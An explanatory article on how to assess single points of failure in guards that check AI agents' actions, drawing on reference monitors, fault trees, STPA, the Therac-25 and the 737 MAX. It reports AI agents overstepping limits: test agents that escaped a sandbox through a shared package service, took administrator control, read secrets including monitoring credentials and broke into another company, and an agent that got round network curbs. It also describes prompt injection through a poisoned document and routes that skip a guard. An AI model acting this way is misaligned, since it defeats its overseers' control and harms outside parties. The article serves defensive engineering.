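# Policy enforcement guards in AI systems: why safety depends on them and how single points of failure are assessed

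## What a policy enforcement guard does and why safety comes to depend on it

A policy enforcement guard is a component that checks what an AI system is about to do against a set of rules and blocks whatever the rules forbid. Operating systems have long used such guards to keep one user's programs away from another user's files. Guards matter for AI because language models now take actions as well as write text. Companies connect these models to databases, email accounts and command lines, where a wrong output can delete a customer's records.

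Once an organisation relies on a guard to prevent some harm, the system is only as safe against that harm as the guard is reliable. Somebody then has to find out how reliable the guard is and identify any single points of failure, which are components whose failure alone could let the harm occur or stop the service. Many of the methods for finding and assessing these components come from safety-critical engineering and computer security.

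### One tool call, from output to effect

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its outputs cause actions such as running code or changing files. The model only produces text. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a slow sales report. Partway through the job, the model outputs a structured passage that names a tool for running database commands and gives the command to run. This passage is a tool call, a request for an action, and the command has not yet run.

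The harness, the ordinary software around the model, reads the passage and identifies the tool and arguments it specifies. Without a guard, the harness would run the command with whatever credentials the company has given it. It would then add the result to the text the model reads before its next output, and the cycle would start again.

The guard sits between the reading of the request and its execution. It compares the proposed action with the policy (the rules that set out which actions the agent may take) and either allows or blocks it. A blocked action never runs, and the harness can return an error message so that the model tries something else. A guard can err by examining a prohibited action and allowing it (a miss) or by blocking a permitted action (a false block). A guard could avoid all misses by blocking every action, but then nobody would use it.

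A guard may not have enough information to judge a tool call from the call alone. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary to the user. Someone has hidden an instruction in the document to send internal data to a stranger's address. If the model follows it, the harness receives a request to send an email, which is normal for this agent. This email is dangerous because an untrusted document influenced it and it carries the contents of a sensitive file. Their guard, FORGE, therefore records which messages and files fed into each action. It blocks an email when the recipient is external and the record shows that both untrusted input and sensitive data fed into it. This makes the guard dependent on the record being correct.

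### A rule in the prompt, a second model, or code

The easiest way to forbid something is to write the rule into the prompt, the instructions the model reads before it starts. The model will often comply, but nothing forces it to. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents in 20% to 78% of tasks broke rules that code could have enforced. In one benchmark, the prompt forbade an airline agent to cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, but the agent could still do it because the cancellation tool did not check.

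A model-based guard adds a second trained model, which reads the proposed action and judges whether the policy permits it. It can apply rules that need interpretation, such as a rule that an agent must not state facts it has made up. But it only makes prohibited actions less likely and does not rule any of them out. Its verdicts come from training, and, as Hong and colleagues point out, nobody can reason formally about how it will behave on the next input.

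In a rule-based guard, ordinary code executes explicit rules. For example, before a cancellation goes through, the code looks up whether any part of the journey has been flown and blocks the cancellation if it has. A clever message from the passenger doesn't affect this check, because the code reads the flight record, not the conversation.

Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in their three benchmarks, or 74%. All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, mostly a check on the arguments of a tool call. With these measures in place, the agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because a refusal with a reason gives the model a chance to correct itself. The other requirements included rules about tone, rules against invented facts, and rules with a key word that needs judgement, such as a ban on offering compensation unless the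 customer "explicitly" asks for it. An engineer can sometimes replace such a rule with a cruder one that code can check, such as locking the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", though this is worse for the customer.

The 74% figure is not a reliable estimate for agents in general. A language model wrote the medical policy, and all three benchmarks concern agents with a narrow job and a short list of tools. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules that applied across tasks. A coding agent that can run any command is closer to these general-purpose agents than to the agents in the three benchmarks.

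Rule-based guards can give guarantees, as Hong and colleagues say, but only if the check runs every time, nobody has altered it, and the code does what its developers think it does. Computer security researchers worked out these conditions half a century ago.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists what this would take. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented the panel's answer. The panel worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program he liked. Keeping outsiders away from the machine does not stop such a user, so the defence has to operate where programs execute and limit what each program can access.

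The panel proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea and gave a reason for each.

The mechanism must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that someone can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked. Anderson argued that if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. The mechanism must also be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness someone can assure, because the system's security depends on it and nobody has grounds for certifying the system without establishing that the mechanism works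 in all cases.

Anderson then applied the requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. The hardware therefore failed the requirement that the check always be invoked. The operating system did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

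Palumbo and colleagues treat an AI agent's language model much as Anderson treated the malicious user, as something that may attempt any action for any reason, and they put the whole defence outside it. Anderson also thought that a limited system was achievable on the machines of 1972 if users could only query a database and could not write programs. The airline agent with its handful of tools resembles that query system, and the coding agent with a command line resembles the open machine that the panel could not certify. A model-based guard has particular difficulty meeting the third requirement, because no known analysis can assure that a large neural network judges every input correctly. The size of GCOS III suggests that rule-based guards can fail the same requirement if they grow.

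In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure would break the policy. The term can mislead because it means only that the system relies on the component, not that the component is reliable. In a guarded agent, even a badly written guard is therefore trusted, while the language model is untrusted no matter how well it behaves.

The trusted computing base consists of all the trusted components and is usually larger than the guard. Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE's includes the code that intercepts each action before it takes effect, the machinery that tracks what influenced what, and the monitor that evaluates the rules. They also assume that the policy expresses what the user meant. If the policy permits something harmful, FORGE will let it through, and their guarantee does not cover the result. The guarantee also does not cover a policy that lets the agent change it.

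### Why the claim rests on the guard

Suppose the software company wants to tell its customers that its coding agent will not change production data, the live records the business runs on, without authorization. This is true only if the model never attempts an unauthorized change or something stops every attempt.

Nobody can currently show that a language model will never attempt a prohibited change. Its output varies from run to run and responds to whatever text it has read, including text written by strangers, and no method can rule out a given output in advance. A claim that prohibited changes will not happen therefore has to rest on whatever stops the attempts. If the guard is the only thing that stops them, the claim can be no stronger than the guard. A guard that lets through one prohibited change in a hundred supports only the claim that the system stops 99% of attempts.

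The argument applies only to harms for which the guard is the last safeguard, so an assessor should begin by identifying those harms. If the agent's database credentials allow only reading, for example, the database itself will refuse the change even if the guard mistakenly allows it, and the mistake has no effect.

There is an obvious objection, which is that a well-behaved model hardly ever attempts anything prohibited, so the quality of the guard hardly matters. The premise has some support. When Hong and colleagues replaced one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, with the later GPT-5, the share of runs that broke a rule on the customer-service benchmark fell from 52% to 20%. To see what such an improvement is worth, it helps to split the expected harm into two factors:

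expected prohibited actions that go through = demands × probability of failure on demand

A demand is an attempt by the agent to take a prohibited action, which the guard must then block. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the guard fails to block such an attempt.

Suppose the company's coding agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, and on average one of them would alter production data without authority, which adds up to 365 prohibited calls a year. If we assume for now that every call reaches the guard, and that the guard misses 1% of the prohibited ones, then about 3.65 unauthorised changes (365 × 0.01) go through each year.

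The same result sounds much better when reported per call. The agent makes 3.65 million calls a year, so the company could truthfully report one unauthorised change per million calls. If false blocks are rare enough, it could also report that the guard handles well over 99.99% of calls correctly. But a guard that allowed everything would also reach 99.99%, because only one call in 10,000 is prohibited. Per-call figures mostly reflect how rare prohibited calls are. If misses occur at random, the company still has roughly a 97% chance of at least one unauthorised change in the first year.

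If a better model cut the attempts in the same proportion as in the study by Hong and colleagues, demands on the guard would fall from 365 a year to about 140, and unauthorised changes from 3.65 to about 1.4. Keeping the original model but using a guard that missed 0.38% of attempts instead of 1% would achieve the same reduction. The objection is right that good behaviour reduces expected harm and that a company should want it. But the guard would still miss one attempt in a hundred. To get down to one unauthorised change in ten years through good behaviour alone, the model would have to make no more than ten attempts a year, and somebody would have to know that it would stay that way.

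The last part of the objection is the weakest, because the company doesn't control the number of demands. A model update or a new kind of task can change it, and an attacker can change it on purpose. If a poisoned document causes the agent to attempt 500 prohibited changes in one afternoon, five are expected to go through, whatever the average was the month before. Even that estimate may be too low. A rule-based guard normally gives the same command the same answer each time, so its 1% failure rate means that its rules miss certain commands, which happen to make up 1% of the usual attempts. Someone who finds one of those commands can get it through every time.

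The first factor describes the agent's recent behavior, while the second describes what happens when the agent behaves badly. A claim that the system will not do something is about the second factor.

### The Therac-25

A check often becomes critical because someone has removed the other protections around it. The standard case in software engineering is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some and seriously injuring others. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the history from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

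The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped build two earlier models. Their computers were added for convenience to hardware that could run without them. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, and it had mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent the machine from operating in a dangerous state. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for this protection and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protections. Some of the software came from the older machines.

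One of the coding errors behind the fatal accidents later turned up in the Therac-20 as well, where it had injured nobody because the interlocks caught its effects. Leveson and Turner conclude that removing the interlocks from the Therac-25 had made its software a single point of failure. They also warn against blaming the software alone, and point to AECL's failure to follow up incident reports and to its unrealistic risk assessments.

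The last accident, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, shows that a small fault can defeat a safety check. While an operator set up a treatment, one routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a counter each time. If the counter was not zero, a second routine checked that part of the machine was in the right position for treatment. The counter was a single byte, which can't hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. The beam came on at full energy with the machine still in the position for aligning the patient, and he may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the 86 prescribed. In Anderson's terms, the check was not always invoked, even though it ran on 255 of every 256 passes.

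In March 1983, AECL had carried out a hazard analysis using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event back to the failures that could cause it. The analysts apparently left the software out. They assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained. They noted that software does not wear out, and they attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and to random disturbances such as alpha particles. The tree did include the computer selecting the wrong energy, with a probability of 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode, with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. The analysis thus treated these errors as very unlikely while ignoring the software, which had taken over the job of preventing them.

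A company can repeat the pattern with an AI agent without noticing. It installs a guard and, because the guard is there, widens the agent's permissions or stops asking engineers to approve each database change. Each step looks reasonable, and the guard's code doesn't change. But a harmful action that the guard misses now reaches the data, when an engineer or a read-only credential would once have stopped it. An assessment made before these changes no longer describes the system.

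After the accidents, AECL analysed the Therac-25 again, this time including the software, and hired an outside consultant to inspect the code. The inspection found no faulty path in beam scanning or energy selection, but it could not give much confidence in either function because the code was too complex and the time too short. AECL fitted both with interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Such independence is easy to lose. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

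## Finding the components whose failure alone would let a prohibited action through

AECL's analysts left the software out of their fault tree for the Therac-25. Someone assessing a guard can easily make a similar mistake, because the usual diagram of an AI agent shows the model, the harness, the guard and the tools, but not the other services and people the guard relies on.

The software company's coding agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose network rules should keep it away from the production database. From inside the sandbox it can reach a package service, an internal server that supplies software libraries to all the company's agents. When the model requests a database command, the harness passes the request to a rule-based guard. The guard fetches the current policy from a policy store and uses an identity service to check which engineer the agent is working for and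 whether that engineer has approved the change. If the guard allows the command, the harness runs it with a credential that can write to production. A few administrators can edit the policy or switch the guard off. A separate tool monitors the sandbox and alerts an on-call engineer, who can stop the agent.

The harm to prevent is an unauthorised change to production data. Engineers have three established methods for finding failures that could lead to it, and each tends to find some that the others miss.

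### Component by component: failure modes and effects analysis

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military set down as a procedure in 1949, the analyst goes through the system one component at a time. For each component the analyst lists the ways it can fail, works out what each failure would do to the whole system, and records how anybody would notice. Many analysts also score severity and likelihood to decide what to fix first. A few rows for the coding agent might look like this:

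| Component | How it fails | Effect | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Its rules do not cover a prohibited command | The command runs | Someone finds the altered data |
| Policy store | It supplies an old or altered policy | The guard enforces the wrong rules | No error appears anywhere |
| Identity service | It reports an approval that nobody gave | The guard allows the change | Someone compares approvals with engineers' own records |
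| Identity service | It stops responding | The guard refuses every change, or allows changes without approval | Engineers complain, but only if the guard refuses |
| Engineer on call | Reads an alert and lets the agent carry on | The agent keeps probing the sandbox | Someone investigates a later incident |

If the policy store supplies the wrong policy, the guard lets prohibited commands through even though its code works correctly. Suppose that faulty updates leave the guard allowing every database command for a total of four days a year before anyone notices. The agent attempts about one prohibited change a day, so about four go through on those days. The guard misses 1% of attempts over the rest of the year, which lets through roughly 3.6 more. A company that tested only the guard would therefore overlook more than half of the expected harm.

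An FMEA is good at exposing components that nobody had thought of as safety equipment, because the analyst has to write at least one row for everything on the list. But the analyst considers one failure at a time, so harms that need two or three failures together rarely show up. Most of the rows in a large table also turn out to describe harmless failures.

### Backwards from the harm: fault trees

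Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with the harm and asks what could directly cause it, then what could lead to each of those causes, and stops at failures that need no further explanation. Causes join at "or" gates, where any one of them is enough, and at "and" gates, where all of them must occur.

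For the coding agent, the tree takes it as given that the model attempts a prohibited change. The change then goes through in any of these cases:

- The guard examines the command and allows it, because
  - the guard's rules or code contain an error (G), or
  - the policy store supplies the wrong policy (P), or
  - the identity service reports an approval that no engineer gave (I).
- The command reaches the database without passing through the guard, because
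  - the harness sends it along a path that skips the guard (H), or
  - the agent gets out of the sandbox through the package service (S), *and* finds a working database credential outside (D), *and* the engineer on call does not stop it in time (R).
- The agent obtains an administrator's credential and uses it to change the policy or switch the guard off (A).

With a plus sign for "or" and a multiplication sign for "and", the whole tree fits on one line:

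harm = G + P + I + H + A + (S × D × R)

A cut set is any group of failures that together cause the harm. It is minimal if every failure in it is needed to cause the harm. The pair {G, P} is a cut set but not minimal, because G alone is enough. This tree has six minimal cut sets: {G}, {P}, {I}, {H}, {A} and {S, D, R}. The five with a single member are the single points of failure, and a flawless guard would remove only one of them.

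The cut sets in a large tree are hard to find by eye, so analysts use software that multiplies out the expression and deletes redundant terms. They can also estimate the chance of harm by multiplying the failure probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding the results. This estimate is accurate enough when the probabilities are small and the failures are independent.

The estimate usually goes wrong by assuming that the failures are independent. If S, D and R each had a one-in-ten chance of happening, multiplying would give a one-in-a-thousand chance of all three. But suppose an engineer gave the package service a database credential so that it could store download statistics. An agent that takes over the package service then also has the credential, and the cut set shrinks to {S, R}. If the engineer on call has also learned to ignore alerts from the sandbox because most of them come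 from tests, little is left to stop the prohibited action once S happens. This makes the package service a sixth single point of failure, even though nobody has changed the guard or the diagram.

Assessors tend to leave out the policy store and the identity service, which another team usually runs and which may be older than the agent. They also tend to overlook shared internal services, such as package servers, log collectors and build machines, because these look like background infrastructure. Administrators' credentials aren't listed as a component, though anyone who holds one can do whatever the guard forbids. The person who answers the alerts is listed in a staff rota instead of a design document. To find these components, an assessor can trace everything the guard reads before it decides, everyone who can change those things, and every other route to the database. For each safeguard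 that depends on somebody acting, the assessor also needs that person's name.

### When nothing breaks: STPA

FMEAs and fault trees are based on the idea that something fails. Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every component works as specified. The analyst treats safety as a control problem and first maps who or what controls what, which actions each controller can take, and what feedback it receives.

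The analyst then looks for ways each control action could be unsafe. A controller may fail to act when it needs to, or act when it should not. It may act too early, too late or in the wrong order. A continuous action may stop too soon or go on too long. For each unsafe case, the analyst asks why a sensible controller might behave that way. The reason is often missing or misleading feedback.

A guard's decision to allow a command can become outdated before the command runs. For example, an engineer approves a database change at 10:00. The guard reads the approval and allows the command, which waits in a queue. At 10:05 the engineer spots a mistake and withdraws the approval, but the command still runs at 10:10. The identity service gave a correct answer, the guard applied its rules correctly, and the harness ran a command that the guard had allowed. The change is still unauthorised, because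 the guard was not notified of the withdrawal.

The engineer on call also controls the agent, by deciding whether to stop it. If the alert reads "unusual network traffic from a test machine", the engineer cannot tell that the agent is escaping the sandbox and may reasonably let it run. A fault tree records this as the single event R. STPA lets the analyst see why R is likely, and the remedy is a more informative alert or a rule that the agent stops unless someone shows the alert to be false.

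STPA produces no probabilities, and two teams can draw different control diagrams of the same system and find different scenarios. So it doesn't replace the fault tree, which is better at showing which combinations of failures matter. An assessor with little time could reasonably use an FMEA to build the inventory, a fault tree to get the cut sets, and STPA to examine the few decisions that a person or the guard has to get right.

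### Rules that forbid single points of failure

The law requires designers in nuclear power and civil aviation to look for single points of failure. For nuclear power, the rule is in Appendix A of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (10 CFR Part 50). Criterion 21 covers the protection system, which detects dangerous conditions in a reactor and starts the equipment that responds to them. The system must have enough redundancy and independence that "no single failure results in loss of the protection function". It must also normally keep the minimum redundancy when an operator takes a component out of service, as a guard's operator does during every software update.

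The Commission's definition of a single failure includes multiple failures caused by one occurrence. If one burned-out cable stops two pumps, that is a single failure, and the design has to survive it. Likewise, if a package service holds the database credential, one occurrence that compromises both is a single failure, even though a fault tree might list the service and the credential separately.

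Appendix A also covers supporting services of the kind that assessors of AI systems overlook. It requires the electricity supply and the cooling water to each work despite a single failure. Under Criterion 5, reactors may share equipment important to safety only if the designers can show that sharing will not significantly impair its safety functions. A company that applied the same criterion to its agents would have to justify letting every sandbox reach the same package service.

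Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations (14 CFR) sets the rule for large passenger aircraft. Its older text, reprinted by CustomsMobile, required any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable", but it did not mention single failures. Guidance from 1988 added that designers should assume any one component could fail on any flight, however unlikely that was. The Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), treats a no-single-failure requirement as part of section 25.1309 itself. Designers must therefore ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that any catastrophic condition is extremely improbable, which *AC 25.1309-1*, a reference article on this guidance, puts at less than one in a billion per flight hour.

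The Federal Aviation Administration has also extended the rule to some pairs of failures. Its regulations had allowed designs in which a latent failure, one that nobody detects when it happens, could persist until a second failure turned it into a catastrophe. The agency's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) cites accidents and incidents to which weak standards for latent failures had contributed. It requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. A guarded agent can also have latent failures. For example, if the sandbox's alerts have been going to a former employee's mailbox since March, the cut set {S, D, R} has effectively had only two members since then.

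In proposed guidance for the same change, the Federal Aviation Administration defined a single failure to include any set of occurrences "that cannot be shown to be independent from each other". The designer must therefore show that two safeguards fail independently before counting them as separate.

### How the 737 MAX came to depend on one sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification with a single point of failure. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

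In the original design, MCAS acted only when the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft as it manoeuvred were both high. Boeing then extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the load stays normal, and dropped the load condition. It also let each activation move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, instead of 0.6. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. A false reading from that sensor was now enough to make the software push the nose down.

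This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. In both cases MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. The two crashes killed 346 people.

During development, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement within seconds, counter it with the controls and, if it went on, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. The ban on single failures concerned catastrophic conditions, so the failure of one sensor was allowed to cause a hazard rated "major". Indonesia's accident investigators found that the rating also meant Boeing did not have to put the hazard through an FMEA or a fault tree analysis, which could have drawn attention to the sensor.

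The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumption in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but had not reproduced the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in service. On the real flights, the false reading also set off other warnings, including a shaking control column and disagreeing airspeed and altitude displays. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a 2012 simulator session and described the outcome as catastrophic.

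On a fault tree, Boeing's reasoning would appear as an "and" gate joining a false sensor reading to a crew that fails to respond. But the false reading set off multiple alarms, which made a slow response more likely, so the two events were not independent. Under the broad definitions in the nuclear and aviation documents, an assessor could have counted them as one failure.

Boeing changed MCAS after the crashes so that it compares both sensors. In 2020 Congress told the aviation regulator to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them, which the regulator does in its current guidance on section 25.1309. An assessor of a guard can ask for the same documentation. If a company claims that the engineer on call will stop the agent, it should be able to produce response times from drills with realistic alerts, at realistic hours, and with the other alarms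 that would sound at the same time.

### Likelihood and joint failures

Critics of the nuclear rule have long argued that it pays too little attention to how likely a failure is and does not deal properly with several failures at once. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005) supports both complaints. The committee, which advises the nuclear regulator, was reviewing a staff proposal to replace or adjust the rule.

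The staff had used reactor risk models to see how the frequency of core damage changes when a system loses some of its redundancy. The frequency rose sharply for some systems and hardly changed for others, with the effect varying by a factor of a hundred. A plant may therefore have to pay for a backup that makes almost no difference. The committee added that the rule sometimes directs attention to events so rare that they may matter little.

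The committee wrote that operating experience had shown the rule was sometimes insufficient for joint failures. Redundancy alone may not protect against common-cause failures, failed support systems or multiple human errors. The regulator had already added separate requirements for such cases, including one for plants that lose their alternating-current power. Appendix A's own list of matters not yet fully worked out includes systematic failures that affect redundant equipment at the same time.

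The committee still didn't recommend abandoning the rule. It said that searching for the worst single failure had forced a systematic study of weaknesses, which had generally led to robust designs, and it agreed with the staff that it was too early to choose a replacement. In 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the question part of its plans for new licensing requirements, Part 53. That part is now in the federal code, and under the eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements* a plant's design features, human actions and management controls must together meet its safety criteria.

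The complaint about likelihood is weaker for AI guards than for reactors. Reactor engineers have decades of failure data, while a company with a new agent has little. AI guards also face attackers, and agents that keep trying other routes when one is blocked, and either can target a component that seldom fails by accident. A rule that works without probabilities is therefore useful for AI guards. But likelihood still has to decide the order of work, because the coding agent has five single points of failure and few companies could duplicate everything behind them at once. If faulty policy updates let through four changes a year and errors in the identity service let through one in a decade, the policy store should come first.

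Joint failures are the more serious problem. A company can technically comply with a no-single-failure rule by adding a second safeguard that uses the same credentials or supplier as the first, or misses the same prohibited actions. Both regulators' broad definitions help because they count failures with one cause as a single failure. But the assessor still has to find that cause by checking the shared services that the diagram leaves out.

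### OpenAI's package service

A shared service of this kind was central to the most serious publicly reported escape by AI agents so far. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills got out of their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main account is the technical report OpenAI published in August.

The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. Agents sometimes needed software libraries, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, partly as a safety measure so that their machines did not have to contact public servers directly. But the service could itself reach the internet, and many research workloads logged in to it with the same credential. Once the agents had compromised the service, they could reach the internet too. Because its failure alone was enough to give them access, the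 service was what fault tree analysis calls a minimal cut set with one member.

OpenAI had also switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Its report concludes that its production guardrails would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI's closer monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions did not compensate for the missing safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated this monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools.

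People received warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also recounts. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not at that point recognize the significance of the messages between agents.

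OpenAI then took the compromised service offline, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential and blocked the flaws it knew about. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Two days later an agent got out again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the package service. OpenAI had fixed individual flaws in the service, but the service was still the only thing between the agents and the internet. A fault tree that included the package service would have shown the remaining risk, because fixing individual flaws does not remove the cut set {package service} from the tree.

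The intrusion at Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day. By then, Axios reports, the agents had also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own infrastructure, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems. An assessor who had counted that tool as an independent safeguard would have had to reconsider whether it was independent.

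In August OpenAI adopted what amounts to a no-single-failure rule. It designed its new network controls so that the compromise of one workload or one supporting service "does not, by itself, allow for unauthorized access to the internet". It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, cut back standing privileges, and extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models above a certain capability use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

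The company also changed the role of the person who answers alerts. In June, the evaluation had continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, on-call teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

A similar failure happened on a smaller scale on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web, with no live connection. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's account, that one network control blocked the agent's direct attempt to contact an outside chatbot, but a gap elsewhere in the network restrictions let it get answers anyway. An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run did not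 stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They ended it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) judged that the upgrades made after the July attack were insufficient.

One gap was enough to give the agent a way out, so OpenAI had not achieved the aim of its August rule in that environment. This is not strong evidence that the rule is bad. In August the company had only "started implementing" its new requirements, and it reserved the strictest for its upcoming Astra model and hacking-related work. The press accounts do not make clear whether this training run had moved to the new standard.

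The incident does expose a weakness in OpenAI's wording of the rule, which concerns the *compromise* of a workload or service. In the September account, the agent reached the chatbot without breaking into anything, through a route that the network restrictions had failed to close. An analyst who asked only what would happen if an attacker took over each component could have missed that route. With STPA, the analyst would also have asked what each service could pass to the outside while working normally.

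OpenAI's safety argument for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The second assumption held up better than the first, since an alert did arrive, but neither the automatic stop nor the people behind it responded adequately. A fault tree should therefore list detecting the escape and stopping the run as separate entries, because an alert only protects if somebody or something acts on it.

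OpenAI has since added blocking controls at what it describes as two independent layers. An assessor would want to know what the layers have in common. For example, if both take their list of permitted destinations from the same configuration file, one wrong line in that file could cause both to allow a prohibited destination.

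## Checking that every action reaches the guard

Better rules cannot prevent failure H in the coding agent's fault tree, where a command reaches the database by a path that skips the guard. An assessor therefore has to find the guard's coverage, the share of the agent's actions that reach it, before examining how well it evaluates them.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called full coverage "complete mediation", meaning that the system must check that every access to every object is authorized. This is close to Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked, but they specified that it also applies during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A repair script that restarts the harness without its guard for ten minutes a month would violate the principle. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of saving time by reusing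 the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since, as it had when the database command ran at 10:10 on an approval withdrawn at 10:05.

### Why the guard's own log cannot prove coverage

A guard's log can't show whether every action reached the guard, because actions that skip the guard leave no entry. Suppose the log for one week lists 70,000 tool calls, each with a decision. If the agent had also made 500 changes by a route that skips the guard, the log would be the same.

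*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for enforcing one set of rules across a company's AI systems, points out that even a strict policy of refusing by default has no effect on an operation that never reaches the guard. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered the log, but Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* that a signed record of decisions does not establish that the guard checked every action (complete mediation).

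The gap can also stay hidden for years. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that unwanted access paths "will not be noticed during normal use", since people seldom try them in their normal work. An AI agent is more likely to find such a path because it may try another way when a command fails, but finding one triggers no alert.

The evidence has to come from a record the guard does not produce. The kernel, the core of the operating system, opens files, starts programs and makes network connections for all other programs. A sensor in the kernel can record most effects, however the agent caused them. If an effect appears in the sensor's record but has no matching entry in the guard's log, the action bypassed the guard.

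### Listing the routes and testing them

The first step is to list every path by which the agent can affect anything outside its permitted area, an audit that *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* recommends. For the coding agent, the database tool is the obvious path. But the agent also runs scripts, starts programs and sends requests to internal services, and any of these might reach production data.

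Zhu and Wang built such a list for agents that can use graphical interfaces and command lines as well as ordinary tools. It has 60 routes, covering 12 kinds of effect through five kinds of interface. In their example, an agent may grant someone read access to a code repository. A guard checks the graphical dialog for this, but an equivalent typed command changes the same stored permissions without a check. The list is versioned, and a program verifies that every route on it crosses an enforcement point. The program rejected all 24 coverage faults they planted. It cannot find unlisted routes, and Zhu and Wang limit their claims to the listed ones.

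*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a class of action as mediated only if the agent has no way to produce the same effect without going through the check. Only 110 of 250 cases qualified. The other 140 had to run in isolation, with validation before their effects became permanent. The software company should apply the same rule and not claim that the guard checks production changes if the guard checks only those made with the database tool.

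Next, engineers use the code and configuration to predict whether each route passes through the guard, and they write down their predictions before testing. A wrong prediction is useful because it shows that somebody has misunderstood the system.

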